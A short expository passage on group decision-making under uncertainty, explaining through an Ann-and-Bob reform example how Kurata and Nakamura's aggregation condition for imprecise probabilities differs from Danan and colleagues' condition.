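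Kurata and Nakamura add a condition for people who are unsure of their own probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bob now both get 30 from the reform in state A and −70 in state B, so it's worthwhile only if A has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it's between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. Danan and colleagues' condition would still let the group adopt 0.8 as its only belief, because 0.8 is within the range its members span, and the group would then choose the reform. Kurata and Nakamura's condition prevents this by requiring the group to consider some weighted average of every combination of probabilities that the members find plausible. Since Ann finds 0.6 plausible and Bob finds 0.3 plausible, the group must consider some probability between those two, and at any such probability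 the reform is worse than the status quo.
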